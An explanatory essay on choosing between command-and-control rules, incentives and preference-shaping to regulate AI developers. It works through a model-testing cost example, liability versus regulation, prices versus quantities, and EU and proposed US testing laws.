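# Command-and-control rules, incentives and preference-shaping in the regulation of AI developers: which instrument fits which safety problem

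## What are the three ways to regulate an AI developer?

An AI developer is a company or group that trains AI models, as distinct from the firms and people who use or adapt them. A developer's decisions, such as how long to test a model before releasing it, can harm people who have no say in them. A government that wants developers to take more care can use three approaches. Command-and-control rules require or forbid particular conduct, incentive instruments change what a developer's choices cost or earn, and preference-shaping tries to change what the people who run the company care about.

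Regulation here means state intervention in the private domain, as defined in Orbach (2012). *What is Regulation?* counts courts and legislatures as regulators alongside government agencies, so a court that orders a company to pay for damage it caused is regulating that company. A profession's own code of conduct is not regulation in this sense unless the state is involved, but it belongs in the comparison because a government can choose to encourage such a code instead of passing a law.

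### The instruments

A command-and-control rule legally requires or forbids certain conduct and sets a penalty for violations. For example, nobody may drive alone on a public road without passing a driving test, however careful they are, and those who try risk a fine or a harsher penalty. A similar law for AI would require developers to test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before releasing it.

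Command-and-control rules differ in how much they specify. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) distinguishes prescriptive regulation, which sets behaviour, technology or processes in some detail, from performance-based regulation, which sets a result and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. Under management-based regulation, the firm must write its own plan for handling risk and follow it. The paper also describes licensing, which requires a firm to get permission before it may sell at all, and treats it as a form of prescriptive regulation. All of these are command-and-control rules in the broad sense, because a firm that fails to comply faces a penalty.

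An incentive instrument leaves the choice to the developer but changes what the developer stands to gain or lose from it. When a city charges drivers to enter the centre at rush hour, they can still drive in, but some take the bus instead. Liability, a legal duty to compensate those one has harmed, works similarly. People who know they must pay for a neighbour's roof if they fell a tree onto it have a reason to be careful. An AI developer might likewise owe compensation to a hospital if attackers used its model to help shut down the hospital's computers. The developer could still release the model untested, but would have more to lose if things went wrong.

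Preference-shaping tries to change what developers and their staff value, so that they take care without being paid or threatened. It usually works through norms, which are shared expectations about conduct that people uphold by approval and disapproval. Most scientists would not invent data even if no one could find out, and AI researchers could come to see releasing an untested model the same way. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued for this approach in 2017. As *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes his argument, Baum warns that regulations may backfire because researchers will look for ways around them, and he expects more from measures that make researchers want to build safe AI. One suggestion is to have researchers state publicly that they care about safety and to remind them when they lapse, in the hope that the discomfort will lead them to want what they said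 they wanted.

### Where the split comes from

The contrast between rules and incentives developed in environmental policy. In 1970 the United States created the Environmental Protection Agency and passed the Clean Air Act, and in 1972 it passed the Clean Water Act. *Command-and-Control Regulation*, a chapter of an OpenStax economics textbook, attributes most of the improvement in American air and water since then to these laws and their amendments. It also reports economists' objections, including that a firm has no incentive to do better once it has met the standard.

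Another objection was cost. Suppose one factory can remove a tonne of some pollutant for $10 and its neighbour can do so only for $50. A rule that makes each of them remove one tonne costs $60. If the cheaper factory removes both tonnes, the air is just as clean for $20, assuming its second tonne costs no more than its first. *Economic Incentives for Environmental Regulation*, a Harvard Kennedy School paper, states the general condition that controlling pollution costs least when every source faces the same marginal abatement cost, which is the cost of removing one more unit. A regulator who doesn't know each factory's costs can't write that allocation into a rule. A charge per tonne produces it anyway, because each factory cuts its pollution until removing the next tonne would cost more than the charge.

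Critics of the older approach did much to establish its name. Short (2007), in *Governing Without Commands or Controls*, traces "command-and-control" to the armed forces, where it means the way a large organisation directs people and resources towards a task. The first American law review article to apply the phrase to regulation, by the legal scholars Krier and Stewart, appeared in 1980 and dealt with the environment. Of the 1,389 law review articles up to 2005 that used the phrase in connection with regulation, Short found that 666 opposed command-and-control, 64 supported it and the rest were neutral. The phrase has a plain meaning, given above, which implies nothing about whether such rules work, though some legal scholars suspect that it has no real content and is only a foil for people who dislike regulation.

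The distinction between incentives and preferences comes from a different source, the economics of crime. Dau-Schmidt (1990), in *An Economic Analysis of the Criminal Law as a Preference-Shaping Policy*, starts from the standard economic model, in which a person ranks the available opportunities and picks the highest. A government can therefore change conduct in two ways. It can use fines, taxes and subsidies to make good conduct the better opportunity, or it can use punishment, rewards and education to make people want to behave well. Economists had focused almost entirely on opportunities because they treated preferences as fixed.

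Dau-Schmidt points out that sometimes only penalties can work, and sometimes only a change of values can. No penalty deters a person who enjoys a crime enough, and a change of values, unless very radical, will not stop an honest person who must steal to survive. Similarly, some AI founders might accept any fine to be first, and a scrupulous company might have to release its model next month or go bankrupt.

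Dau-Schmidt divides policies differently from environmental economists. In his scheme a prison term and a pollution tax both act on opportunities, whereas an environmental economist would separate a criminal prohibition from a tax. Combining the two distinctions gives three categories: command-and-control rules, incentives and preference-shaping. No one person seems to have invented this scheme, and it has many rivals. Kenneth Richards of Indiana University once summarised more than a dozen ways of sorting regulations, each with six or seven labels, as The Regulatory Review's *Regulation's Four Core Components* (2012) recounts. But threefold versions recur, as in a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong that offers persuasion, direct controls and incentives as the alternatives for reducing emissions. In AI safety, Baum's paper comes closest. According to *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive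 Survey* (2023), it weighs constraints on designers against incentives, finds drawbacks in each, and notes that constraints assume that designers do not want to choose beneficial designs.

The best-known division of policy instruments into three types is "carrots, sticks and sermons", which the political scientist Evert Vedung developed for policy evaluators. Sticks are regulation, carrots are economic means and sermons are information. According to Olejniczak et al. (2025), the scheme sorts instruments by how much authoritative force governments use. Vedung started from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's division of power into coercive, remunerative and normative.

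A sermon in Vedung's sense differs slightly from preference-shaping because information can change conduct without changing values. A developer that learns its tests miss half of a model's dangerous abilities may test for longer purely out of self-interest. Dau-Schmidt deliberately left information out of the two-way scheme, which assumes that people already know the facts, and notes that without this assumption there might be other ways to influence them, such as giving them information.

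### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps show which part of a developer's calculation each instrument changes. A developer has finished training a model and must choose t, the number of weeks to test it before release. Each week costs $10 million in staff, computing and delayed sales. Without testing, the model has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. Every four weeks of testing halve that chance, so after t weeks it is 10% × 2^(−t/4). An accident does $2 billion of harm. The developer bears $200 million of this in lost customers and repairs, and other people bear the remaining $1.8 billion. The $1.8 billion is the external harm, meaning the part of an activity's harm that falls on people other than those who profit from it.

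The developer cannot know in advance whether an accident will happen, so it multiplies the loss by its chance. Ten per cent of $200 million is $20 million, which makes the developer's expected cost, in millions of dollars,

10t + 20 × 2^(−t/4).

Each week of testing costs 10. After t weeks, the expected loss from an accident is falling at a rate of 20 × (ln 2 / 4) × 2^(−t/4) per week, which is about 3.5 at the start and less afterwards. Testing always costs more than it saves, so a developer that considers only its own costs does no testing.

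Counting the harm to everyone changes one number. Ten per cent of $2 billion is $200 million, and the sum becomes

10t + 200 × 2^(−t/4).

Expected harm now falls at a rate of 34.7 × 2^(−t/4), which starts well above 10. Further testing is worthwhile until this rate drops to 10, which happens when 2^(t/4) = 3.47, or t = 4 × log₂(3.47), about 7.2 weeks.

| Weeks of testing | Chance of accident | Testing cost ($m) | Developer's expected loss ($m) | Developer's total ($m) | Everyone's expected harm ($m) | Total for everyone ($m) |
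|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 20 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 5% | 40 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 140 |
| 7.2 | 2.9% | 72 | 5.7 | 77.7 | 57.4 | 129.4 |
| 12 | 1.25% | 120 | 2.5 | 122.5 | 25 | 145 |

Even the best amount of testing, 7.2 weeks, leaves an almost 3% chance of a $2 billion accident, because at these prices a further month of testing would cost more than it saves.

Compared with no testing, 7.2 weeks of testing cost the developer a net $58 million or so and spare outsiders about $128 million in expected harm. In principle, both could gain if the outsiders paid the developer an amount between those figures to run the tests. Dau-Schmidt makes the same point about theft, where potential victims could pay thieves to stop, and suggests that such bargains do not solve the problem because they are hard to enforce and it costs too much to include everyone. Bargaining is harder still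 for the future victims of an AI accident, because they do not know who they are.

This leaves the government's instruments, each of which alters the developer's sum in its own way.

A command-and-control rule adds an expected penalty for non-compliance to the developer's sum. Suppose the law requires 7.2 weeks of testing. If the developer tests for less, its sum becomes 10t + 20 × 2^(−t/4) + qF, where F is the size of the penalty and q is the chance that the authorities impose it. If it tests for 7.2 weeks or more, the sum is unchanged.

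Incentive instruments mostly change the costs a developer already faces. A subsidy for testing lowers the testing cost of 10. Liability raises the developer's loss from an accident above 20, and would raise it to 200 if the developer had to compensate all the harm. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the external harm an activity causes. Here the developer would pay 180 × 2^(−t/4) at release, whether or not an accident follows.

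Preference-shaping changes how much the developer cares about harm to others. Let w be how much the people in charge mind a dollar of harm to others, compared with losing a dollar of their own. The sum then gains a term w × 180 × 2^(−t/4), although no money changes hands. At w = 0, the developer is indifferent to harm to others and tests for 0 weeks. At w = 1, it gives that harm the same weight as its own costs, as society as a whole would.

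### Where the borders blur

The formulas also show how similar the instruments are. A rule needs a penalty, and a penalty puts a price on breaking the rule. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, made a similar point in an 1897 passage that Orbach quotes, describing a legal duty as a prediction that a court will make people suffer for doing, or failing to do, certain things.

The economist Gary Becker turned this into a formula in 1968. As Dau-Schmidt explains it, Becker treated the criminal penalty as a Pigouvian tax, whose expected value ought to equal the external harm of the crime. Because the authorities do not catch everyone, the actual penalty has to equal the harm divided by the chance of conviction. An untested release in the example imposes an expected $180 million of harm on outsiders. If the authorities catch and fine one such release in four, Becker's fine is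 $720 million. A developer that weighs only costs would then run the tests, because skipping them saves $58 million but carries an expected penalty of $180 million. If the fine were $100 million, the expected penalty would be $25 million, and the same developer would release the model untested.

Liability also resembles command-and-control. It leaves the developer free to choose, but the state enforces a court's order to pay just as it enforces a testing rule. Short notes that command-and-control is commonly defined as a coercive system with sanctions attached, which doesn't distinguish it from other kinds of law.

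A fine can also express disapproval. Dau-Schmidt's main thesis is that criminal punishment serves this purpose as well as deterrence, promoting norms by shaping the preferences of offenders and the wider population. It is disputed whether laws change what people want or only what they expect to happen to them.

Norms are similarly ambiguous, since the approval of colleagues is itself a kind of reward. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists social incentives alongside economic and legal ones, but allows that some actors value compliance with norms for its own sake. Baum's measures for making researchers want safe AI include enlisting allies such as car manufacturers and the military. Baum reasons that researchers will try to satisfy these organisations to get their funding, which makes this measure an incentive in the ordinary sense.

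Rules and prices still differ in who decides how long a developer tests. With a testing rule, the government picks 7.2 weeks and enforces it with a penalty. With a charge or liability, the government sets the amount owed for harm and the developer picks the number of weeks. A flat fine is as large for a developer that tests for six weeks as for one that does not test at all, so a calculating developer tests for 7.2 weeks or for none, and never for an eighth week. Liability gives a developer some reason to test for each additional week, though a smaller one each time. Dau-Schmidt, following the legal economist Steven Shavell, points out that where robbery and murder carry the same penalty, a robber has an incentive to kill the witnesses. A regulator can soften the effect of a flat fine by making it grow with the shortfall, which makes the rule more like a charge.

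A prohibition also differs from a price because paying the fine doesn't entitle the offender to repeat the act, whereas a driver who pays to enter the city centre may come back tomorrow on the same terms. Dau-Schmidt notes that courts punish repeat offenders more severely even when the later offence does no more harm than the earlier one, which would make little sense if the penalty were a price. He infers that society gives the offender's gain no weight, whereas Becker's formula sets it against the harm. He treats parking violations as an exception, closer to private wrongs that the state enforces. An AI testing rule could work as either a price or a prohibition. It is in effect a price if a company can keep paying fines and releasing untested models, but it is still a prohibition if the regulator raises the fine each time and finally withdraws the company's permission to sell.

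Preference-shaping, unlike rules and incentives, does not depend on enforcement. If the chance of detection falls to zero, so does the expected penalty for breaking the testing rule. If no court can trace an accident to the model, expected liability falls to zero too. The term with w, the weight the developer itself puts on harm, depends on neither detection nor tracing. This difference is hard to observe from outside while enforcement works, because a developer that must pay for all the harm and a developer that fully cares about it minimise the same sum, and both test for 7.2 weeks.

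## What decides which instrument suits a safety problem?

The best instrument for a safety problem depends on which failures the problem is prone to. Regulators misjudge costs, companies go bankrupt and victims never find out who harmed them, and these failures weaken some instruments more than others. If a regulator knew every cost and caught every offender, the choice would hardly matter, because a rule, a tax or liability could each get the developer in the running example to test for 7.2 weeks.

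### Who knows, who can pay and who gets sued

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors in choosing between liability and safety regulation, which controls conduct before any accident. The factors are differences in knowledge between the state and private parties, the chance that an injurer could not pay for the harm, the chance that the injurer would not be sued, and the cost of running each system.

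Two cases show how these grounds apply. In one, a model helps attackers cause the $2 billion disaster of the running example. In the other, a developer's chatbot gives 100,000 people wrong advice about their phone bills, and each loses $40.

Liability suits risks that the private party understands better than the state does, because it lets that party decide which precautions are worth their cost. The chatbot's developer has this advantage because it can read the complaints, see which questions the chatbot gets wrong and compare ways of fixing them. The advantage is smaller for the disaster. The developer still knows its own model best, but there is no record of past disasters to learn from, and a government may know more about the weapons that attackers could build. The developer may also be too optimistic. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that overconfidence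 is common among the makers of the most capable AI models, a young industry with many start-ups. Trout's employer insures AI risks, so this conclusion suits its business.

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full compensation it would owe. A developer worth $500 million can lose no more than that, so it acts as though the $2 billion disaster would cost $500 million. Trout adds that a company that expects a government rescue also treats its losses as capped. Neither problem arises with the phone bills, because the total harm is $4 million.

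The chance of escaping a lawsuit weakens liability in both cases, for different reasons. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $40. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, warn that relying heavily on liability may undercompensate groups whose losses are individually small but large in total. Victims of the disaster would have good reason to sue, but they would need to show which model the attackers used. Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. If the attackers were equally likely to have used any of five developers' models, each developer would have a 20% chance of being the cause, so none would have to pay.

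In the disaster case, liability is cheaper to run than inspection, because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors draw salaries every year. That saving is small compared with an expected harm of $200 million per untested release. In the phone-bill case, 100,000 separate lawsuits would cost far more than the $4 million at stake, whereas a regulator could check one chatbot and order a correction.

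Together, the four grounds favour a rule for the disaster. For the phone bills they conflict, since the developer knows most and can pay but will probably never have to. Letting victims sue as a group would help. So would a charge based on the number of errors, since a tax does not depend on anyone suing, as Shavell (2011) points out in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*. To set the charge, the state must estimate the expected harm, which is feasible for billing errors but very hard for disasters. The developer also faces some market pressure. Trout argues that markets discipline companies better for small harms and for harms to their own customers, who can leave, than for disasters that harm strangers.

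Shavell concludes that liability should mostly handle ordinary accidents, and that activities posing significant hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), finds that neither liability nor regulation works perfectly alone, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers escape suits or cannot pay.

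### Prices and quantities

A regulator that acts before any accident must still choose between putting a price on a precaution, which is an incentive instrument, and ordering a set amount of it, which is a command-and-control rule. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), finds no general reason to prefer either, because a regulator needs the same information to set the right price as to set the right amount.

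Prices and orders have different effects when the regulator misjudges a company's costs. If a precaution turns out to be more expensive than expected, a company facing a price takes less of it, while a company under an order takes the same amount and spends more. Weitzman's formula compares these two mistakes.

Let q be the amount of the precaution. Weitzman treats it as something desirable, such as clean air. For AI it could be the weeks of testing before release, the share of a company's models that outside experts examine, or the computing power that a developer refrains from using. The formula needs three numbers:

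- C'' is how much the cost of one more unit rises with each unit added. It is positive, because the easy precautions come first.
- B'' is how much the benefit of one more unit changes with each unit added. It is negative, because each extra week of testing finds fewer problems than the last.
- s² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of one more unit, meaning the average of the squared error.

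The advantage of the price over the fixed quantity is then

s² (B'' + C'') / (2 C''²).

The regulator should use a price when the advantage is positive and fix the quantity when it is negative. With s² = 1 and C'' = 2, the advantage is 1 × (−1 + 2) / 8 = +0.125 if B'' = −1, and 1 × (−6 + 2) / 8 = −0.5 if B'' = −6.

To derive these numbers, suppose the next unit costs the company 1 more than the regulator thought. Under a price, the company cuts back until its marginal cost again equals the price, a cut of 1/C'', or half a unit. The best cut for society is 1/(C'' − B''), where one more unit again costs as much as it is worth. The loss from a different cut is ½(C'' − B'') times the square of the difference between the two cuts.

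| | B'' = −1 | B'' = −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut for society | 0.333 | 0.125 |
| Cut under a price | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cut under a fixed quantity | 0 | 0 |
| Loss under a price | 0.042 | 0.563 |
| Loss under a fixed quantity | 0.167 | 0.063 |
| Advantage of the price | +0.125 | −0.5 |

A company that cuts back when its costs are high does roughly what society wants if benefits change gently with the amount supplied, but if they change steeply, the cut does more damage than it saves. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them would waste money, because some could fly more cheaply than others, but offering a price per flight would leave the number uncertain, and too few planes would mean disaster.

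Several features of AI favour fixing the quantity. Prices do better when many companies have unrelated costs, because a single price steers the work to whoever can do it cheaply. The few companies that build the most capable models use similar chips and methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together. Weitzman also shows that prices do worse when the cost of a precaution tends to be high just when its benefit is high. This could easily be true of testing, since a more capable model may take longer to test and be able to do more harm. In the case with B'' = −1, a covariance of 0.5 between cost and benefit would change the advantage of prices from +0.125 to −0.125.

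Prices are also risky when marginal cost barely rises, as in the running example, where every week costs $10 million. A subsidy of $9 million a week would lead that developer to test for the ideal 7.2 weeks. If the true cost were $11 million a week, the developer would test for only about three weeks under the same subsidy, although the ideal would have fallen only to 6.6. The Pigouvian tax avoids this problem because it follows the expected harm as testing increases, instead of staying at one rate. Weitzman compared only simple signals, so his result does not count against such schedules.

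The formula is also seriously limited because it uses only the slopes near the target, and Weitzman derives it for small errors about cost. AI harm may jump instead of rising smoothly, for example if slightly shorter testing misses a model's ability to help build a weapon. Suppose that with B'' = −1 society loses an extra 10 whenever q falls at least 0.4 below the target. The slopes at the target are the same as before, so the formula still gives +0.125 in favour of the price. Yet under the price, whenever costs turn out 1 higher than expected, the company cuts q by 0.5 and society loses the 10. A regulator that knew where the drop was could set a higher price to avoid it, but with a new AI model nobody is likely to know. Weitzman advises against trying to "fool around" with prices when benefits change abruptly, as when a river becomes too dirty for swimming.

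### Reversibility, rivals and speed

These comparisons work best for harms that money can repair, companies that decide separately and industries that change slowly. AI often meets none of these conditions.

Curl and Rozenshtein favour prevention for harms that nobody can undo, such as physical injury or interference in an election, and for harms that arrive too fast for a remedy, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A court can order a refund for a $40 loss, but no remedy can reverse a death. Liability can still help with irreversible harm, because the threat of having to pay influences developers before any accident. But part of its value comes from courts and companies learning from past cases, which is a reasonable way to improve a billing chatbot but a poor one when the first accident could kill thousands of people.

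The running example leaves out rivals. If a competitor releases a similar model early and takes the developer's customers, each week of testing costs more than $10 million, so the competitor's haste makes the first developer less careful too. Liability makes a company pay for the accidents it causes but not for this pressure on others. A rule that binds every competitor removes the advantage of going first, but Curl and Rozenshtein point out that where new companies can enter easily, rules that bind only established ones may shift the activity to less scrupulous providers. Companies also share a reputation. Trout compares a major AI accident to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and expects it to damage the whole industry's standing, including that of careful developers.

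Weitzman notes that a regulator's chosen instrument stays in force until the regulator revises it. AI can change a great deal in that time. Colorado enacted a law on bias in automated decisions in May 2024 and then delayed it until at least June 2026. During those two years, OpenAI's o1 model brought a sudden improvement in mathematics, and AI coding tools went from completing a programmer's lines to working on their own. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated advance rules cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in use, and that mechanisms that respond after harm has occurred deserve more attention. A court has the advantage of judging a case on the facts known by then, while a tax rate goes out of date much as a rule does.

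Rules written in advance to prevent an irreversible disaster go out of date quickly as AI changes, but a court case would come only after the disaster. Requiring each company to write and update its own safety plan is a partial answer, since such a rule goes out of date more slowly than one that prescribes a particular test.

### Seven factors for lawmakers

Curl and Rozenshtein wrote their guide for policymakers after American state legislators had introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in a single year and enacted almost 150. Their seven design factors partly overlap with the tests above.

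| Factor | What a lawmaker should weigh | Closest test above |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention or response | Whether to act before harm or after it | Reversibility |
| Defence or offence | Whether to protect likely targets or restrict dangerous abilities | None |
| Concentration of power | Whether the measure leaves AI in fewer hands | Effect on rivals, in part |
| Upstream or downstream | Controls on chips or data are blunter than controls on particular uses | None |
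| Enforcement | Whether anyone can observe violations and punish them | Escape from suit, running costs |
| Least-cost avoider | Who can prevent the harm most cheaply | Knowledge |
| Right tool | Whether something other than regulation would work better | None |

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that certainty of punishment matters far more than severity, so money may be better spent on monitoring than on raising maximum fines. This contradicts Becker's formula, in which a larger fine makes up for a smaller chance of catching the offender. Their argument relies on research into crime, and a company with lawyers and accountants may calculate more like Becker's offender than a burglar does. Still, it would be risky to assume that a huge but unlikely fine can replace inspectors.

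Looking for the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost, extends Shavell's question about knowledge beyond the state and the developer. If a chatbot gives false medical information, the developer could have trained it to be more cautious, the company offering it could have added warnings, and the user could have checked the information. Curl and Rozenshtein admit that people will disagree about whose precaution would have cost the least.

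The three factors without a counterpart bring in options beyond regulating developers. Better ventilation and faster vaccine development, for instance, would protect people from an engineered disease whichever model helped to design it. But the list does not treat ability to pay as a separate factor, includes nothing like Weitzman's comparison, and gives no way to weigh one factor against another. Curl and Rozenshtein acknowledge that the factors can conflict. Encouraging developers to publish their models for anyone to run, for example, spreads power more widely but makes it harder to enforce rules and keep dangerous abilities from attackers.

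### A choice that comes before the tests

Most of these tests assume that companies will build and sell AI systems, and that the task is to make them safer. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), warns that this assumption is already a choice about values. Kaminski criticizes risk regulation, meaning laws that measure and reduce risks and largely accept those that remain in return for the technology's benefits. Such laws tend to try to fix a technology without considering whether people should use it at all, which Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a short statement of the argument, calls "a significant normative choice".

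Kaminski identifies further problems that risk regulation has brought from other fields. It handles measurable harms better than harms to dignity or fairness, and it usually doesn't compensate victims. It can also make political decisions look technical. American regulators used a conversion factor of one hundred to judge from animal studies how dangerous a substance in food was to people. The number looked scientific, but choosing it was a policy decision. The 7.2 weeks in the running example have the same weakness, because the arithmetic does not determine whether the people at risk should have to accept the remaining chance of disaster.

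An economist could reply that the method allows for a ban if a system's expected harm would exceed its benefits however much it was tested. This reply works only for harms that someone has expressed in money. Kaminski doesn't reject risk regulation, and thinks it may in many ways be a good enough fit for AI. AI regulators could also borrow from its more cautious forms, such as American drug law, which keeps a medicine off the market until regulators have judged it safe enough.

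### A checklist

Each of these questions bears on the choice of instrument for a particular safety problem:

1. Should anyone build or use the system for this purpose? If not, the government needs a ban, not a price.
2. Who knows most about the risk and can reduce it most cheaply? If it is the developer, liability or a charge makes use of that knowledge.
3. Could the injurer pay for the worst harm, and would anyone succeed in suing it? A "no" to either favours acting before the harm.
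4. What would each instrument cost to run, including in years without accidents?
5. Does harm rise steadily as care falls, or jump? Steady harm suits a price, and a jump suits a fixed requirement.
6. Can anyone undo the harm? If not, prevention deserves more weight.
7. Does one developer's haste make others less careful? If so, a rule should bind them all at once.
8. How soon will the facts behind the instrument change, and who can revise it by then?
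9. Can outsiders see whether the developer takes care? If they can't, penalties and liability will both be weak, and the values of the people inside the company matter more.

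## Can a government prescribe how AI models must be tested?

A government can order developers to test their models, as the European Union already does, but it is harder to define in law what counts as a good enough test. Engineers agree on how to measure whether a car's brakes work, but AI researchers have no comparable agreement on how to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The leading developers also replace their models several times a year.

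### Four ways to write the order

Suppose lawmakers worry that a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability of its time, could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. They could write the duty to test for this in four forms, shown here in invented wording:

- A named procedure, which Clark and Hadfield would call prescriptive: "Before release, the developer must put the 300 questions in Annex A to the model, with its refusals switched off, and report the score."
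- A required result, or performance-based rule: "The developer may not release a model that makes a novice more than five percentage points likelier to complete the laboratory steps in Annex B."
- A required risk-management process, or management-based rule: "The developer must write down how it will look for dangerous biological abilities and which findings would stop a release, and must follow that plan."
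- A general principle: "The developer may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of helping people make biological weapons."

A testing standard is a stated procedure for finding out whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves unsafely.

In the running example, seven weeks of testing bring the chance of an accident down from 10% to about 3%, so for that model "test for seven weeks" and "get the chance below 3%" are practically the same order. If the developer's next model starts at 20%, seven weeks leave a chance of about 6%, while the 3% limit makes the developer test for eleven weeks, which is also close to the ideal. If instead someone invents tests that halve the risk every two weeks rather than every four, the developer reaches 3% in three and a half weeks and can stop there under the limit, while the seven-week order makes it spend another $35 million on testing.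 The ideal in that case would be about 5.6 weeks, which is longer than the limit requires and shorter than the seven-week order.

A required result adapts better on the whole, but the arithmetic leaves out the fact that nobody can measure a 3% chance of disaster. Developers have test scores instead, so any limit a regulator enforces will apply to those scores, an easily measured proxy for what the regulator cares about.

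A process rule lets the developer choose a number, so the regulator doesn't have to set one. In the example, a developer that counts only its own costs would write the shortest plan the regulator accepts.

The effect of a principle depends heavily on its wording. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill discussed below, defined catastrophic risk as acceptably mitigated if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk. Suppose the untested model in the example would bring society benefits worth $1 billion. Its expected harm is $200 million, so on a literal reading it passes without testing. But seven weeks of testing would cost $70 million and remove $140 million of that expected harm. Under a principle requiring every precaution worth its cost, the developer would have to run the tests.

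### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats principles and rules as the ends of a spectrum and recommends moving from principles towards rules over time. Specific rules give developers more certainty than principles do and are easier to enforce, but they can soon go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, and they suit a regulator that does not yet know which conduct would best serve its aim.

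Schuett and colleagues want lawmakers to begin by requiring developers to follow high-level principles for safe development. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers do this, while governments urgently build up expertise. Some duties could be written as rules from the start, and the rest should become more specific as knowledge improves.

The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, and the chapter accepts that anyone who rejects them might prefer more rules. The chapter assumes that the technology's risks are poorly understood and change fast, and that many safety practices are still new. It assumes that developers are best placed to invent better practices, that their incentives do not match the public interest, and that they can cope with an unclear law. It also assumes that regulators lack expertise and information, but are better at judging whether a company's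 practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.

The advice depends most on that last assumption, which is often true in other fields but may not hold for AI. When a developer reports that it found no dangerous abilities, the regulator has to work out whether the model lacks them or the tests missed them, and this may take nearly as much skill as designing the tests. A restaurant inspector, by contrast, can recognise a dirty kitchen without being able to write a cookbook, because the inspector knows what dirt looks like. Incentives make the regulator's job harder, because a principle gives discretion to a company with a reason to test too little. A government that adopted the principles but put off the oversight and the hiring would be following the part of the advice that is least useful alone.

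### Testing duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is close to this pattern. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", identified mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Schuett and colleagues, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Article 55 also requires the evaluations to use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to include adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Because the Act does not specify a protocol, its testing requirements change as the state of the art changes.

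A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter write a framework covering four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They state in advance how much risk they would accept and send the AI Office a report on each model they release. Their testers must try to draw out a model's full abilities, as a determined attacker would. Developers must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model closely resembles one already known to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

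The Code is mostly a process rule, with a few requirements about the quality of tests. Signing is optional, and Meta refused in 2025. The Act still binds developers that do not sign, and they must satisfy the Commission by other means.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission had no power to enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a developer that refuses, or that breaks the Act's duties, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. They do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the Commission may discover that a company tested badly only once people are using the model.

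### Three American bills, and an approval that already exists

The United States has no federal law prescribing how AI models must be tested, though members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals by December 2026. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, under which the Department of Energy would run compulsory tests on the most powerful models before they reached the market.

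Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three newer bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who runs the tests and how much a developer must prove.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill in July. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and draw up a licensing scheme for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would check on developers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that welcomed the bill, notes that it included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Trahan's revised version sets no binding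 federal safety standards, making it the least prescriptive of the three.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company could release an advanced model. It too would rely on independent verification organisations to do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against the government's own safety standards before release and before internal use.

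| | Who tests | What the developer must satisfy | How the government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, with outside evaluators under the Code; the Commission may run its own tests | State-of-the-art evaluation and its own risk framework | Asks the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fines refusal |
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Blocks dangerous models |
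| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release | Withholds approval |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the company | Government safety standards | Blocks release; can also issue emergency orders |

The SAFE AI Act would cover models used inside companies, which rules that start at release miss. This matters because a developer can use a powerful model for months before selling it. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the bills but see timing as its biggest problem. The emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. By then, developers might have replaced every model that Congress had in mind.

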